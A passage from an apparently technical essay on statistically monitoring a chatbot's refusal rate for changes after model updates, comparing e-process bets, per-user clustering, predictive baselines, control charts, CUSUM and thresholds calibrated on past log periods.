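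Returning users make these bets unfair again. If the model refused 25 of a user's 100 messages last week, the expected refusal share in that user's next session is much closer to 25% than to 5%. Removing user identifiers from the data doesn't fully solve this, because a run of refusals is still evidence that such users are active.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain that a guarantee for one stream of data can fail if the decision to stop uses other streams. A bet on refusals must therefore be fair given all the information that influences the bets or the decision to stop, including other scores and user identities.

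### One bet per user

Combining all of a user's replies into one bet allows for any dependence between that user's sessions. Molitor and colleagues use an e-process that does this, treating each respondent as a cluster. In their simulations, repeated testing gave a false positive rate of 35% with ordinary p-values and below 5% with the e-process. The guarantee holds for large samples and requires respondents to be drawn independently from one population.

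Chatbot users keep coming back, so their data, unlike a survey respondent's, is never complete. One solution is to score only each user's first week. Each person then enters the test once, and later visits don't affect it. However, the test ignores regular users, who may send most of the traffic, and each result arrives a week late. It can also signal a change when an advertising campaign attracts a different kind of newcomer, even if the model hasn't changed.

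Whole users are also the wrong unit to shuffle for some questions. Song gives the example of patients who arrive one after another, each with a series of measurements. Shuffling whole patient records can test for a change between earlier and later patients, but not for a change within each record. A model update is usually the second kind of change, because it falls in the middle of many users' records at once.

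The operator could instead bet on the difference between two future weeks for the same user. If the user's weeks are interchangeable when nothing changes, this bet is fair whatever the user's usual refusal rate. But a pair of weeks provides evidence only if the model changes between or during them, so the operator's wealth stops growing after that pair. Comparing every new week with the same old week would let evidence accumulate, but that bet isn't fair once the operator has seen the old week. A user who had unusually few refusals in the old week will probably have more later, even if the model stays the same.

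### Modelling the next reply

The bettor can also replace the constant baseline with a prediction qₜ, the probability of a refusal given the past:

e = 1 + λ(Xₜ − qₜ)

If the replies in a session always agree, qₜ is 5% for the first reply and 0% or 100% for the rest, so the later bets neither win nor lose. With a correlation of 0.3, qₜ is about 34% after an initial refusal and 3.5% after an initial answer. The prediction can also use the prompt, the time of day and the user's earlier sessions, and returning users then no longer make the bets unfair. Of the three methods, only this one can handle sessions, users and prompts together.

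It is also the easiest to get wrong. If a new group of users raises the true refusal rate 0.6 points above the prediction, the bettor's wealth grows as fast as it would after a real change in the model. Even a smaller excess breaks the guarantee. Li's monitor allows for such errors by testing only whether scores, which range from 0 to 1, have fallen more than 0.05 below the baseline. In the refusal example, an allowance of 0.3 points would halve the detectable part of a 0.6-point rise, so detection would take about four times as long.

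The predictor must not learn from replies that came after the change, or it will start to treat the new behaviour as normal. An operator can prevent this by fitting the predictor to logs from a pinned snapshot and then freezing it, but a frozen predictor becomes less accurate as the traffic changes. Farran's method has a related weakness because it ranks each new observation among all earlier ones, so the evidence fades as changed observations accumulate.

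### Control charts

Factories have monitored processes with control charts since the 1920s, and Dolin and colleagues mention studies that use them for medical AI. The simplest chart signals when a value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, as NannyML's default thresholds do. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, this rule gives a false alarm on average once every 370 days when nothing has changed.

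A chart of daily refusal rates will give too many false alarms if its limits are based on too small a standard deviation. With 2,857 independent replies a day and a 5% refusal rate, the standard deviation would be 0.41 percentage points. Session clustering with a design effect of 2.2 raises it to 0.61 points, so limits based on 0.41 would signal on about one in 23 days when nothing has changed. If refusal rates also vary between days with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the total is 0.92 points, and the same limits would signal falsely on nearly one day in five.

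Using the observed variation between days corrects the limits only if that variation is estimated accurately. Many charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive days. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is only 71% of the true value, and about one day in 30 falls outside the limits even when the model has not changed.

In 1988 Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model and charting the errors of its one-day forecasts. If the model is right, the errors are independent and the usual limits work. However, the forecasts adapt to a lasting change, so with a correlation of 0.5, the full change appears in the error on the first day but only half of it appears on later days.

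Wide limits also make a simple chart slow to detect small changes. With a standard deviation of 0.92 points, a lasting rise of 0.6 points would take about 100 days on average to produce a signal. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes faster because it adds up each day's excess over an allowance, restarting from zero when the total becomes negative. It has the same form as an e-detector that keeps only its richest bettor, but a conventional CUSUM's threshold comes from a model of the data or from past periods.

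### Thresholds from past periods

Logs from periods when a pinned snapshot was in use can show how much any statistic, including KS or MMD, varies without a change in the model. The operator computes the statistic for each of K past periods and for the current one, then calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, using the K past values in place of the shuffled ones. This works if the current period is exchangeable with the past ones. Dependence within a period doesn't invalidate the test, because every period has it.

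With K past periods, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + K), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 past periods and a test at the 1% level needs 99. If the statistic compares two weeks, 19 separate pairs require 38 weeks of logs. An operator who wants a 5% chance of any false alarm in a quarter would naturally use the largest daily value in the quarter as the statistic, which requires 19 past quarters, or almost five years of logs.

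Even 19 periods give an imprecise threshold, because the 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible histories. For one history in 20, the threshold is so low that the false alarm rate in later periods is above about 15%. With 99 periods, that figure falls to about 9%. A dependable 5% threshold for a weekly statistic therefore requires nearly two years of logs from one snapshot.

Large experimentation platforms can much more quickly collect comparisons where nothing changed. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking Meta's experiments every day. Returning users make the daily results correlated, so the method estimates these correlations from past A/A tests and converts them into an effective number of days. For example, if any two days had a correlation of 0.1, 14 days would be worth about six independent days. On about 2,000 real experiments,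 the method's false positive rate was consistent with its 10% target. But the two groups in an A/A test share the same news, while one product's log contains only one sequence of weeks, each with different news.

Li's comparison includes a CUSUM-type detector, Page-Hinkley, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. Its false alarm rates were 8% and 3% on the two datasets, within the 10% target. It detected a small change in the judge in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process. Li could generate the 60 streams by sampling repeatedly from a fixed set of answers, but an operator can't do that with past weeks of traffic.

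Changing traffic is the main threat to this kind of calibration. In *RAW*, the refusal rate of a pinned GPT-4-Turbo snapshot tripled within months, probably because the prompts changed, so a threshold from the first few weeks would have raised repeated alarms. If prompts become slightly riskier every week, the newest week tends to have the highest refusal rate, and comparing it with the previous 19 weeks can raise an alarm almost every time. Growth in traffic can instead lead to missed changes, because weeks with more data are less noisy and an old threshold becomes too high to detect small changes. Adjusting the statistic for the mix of prompts helps only with differences that the operator has measured.

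Using only recent weeks makes the past data more like the present but leaves fewer periods for calibration. Dependence that fades slowly causes a similar problem, even if the traffic has no trend. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves a guarantee for real-time detection with past data, but it requires a stationary series whose dependence fades quickly enough. For an event in the middle of a recorded series, the paper does not need this mixing condition, because data from both before and after are available. An operator who can wait a few weeks before judging an alarm may therefore get a more reliable comparison, but users will have the changed model in the meantime.
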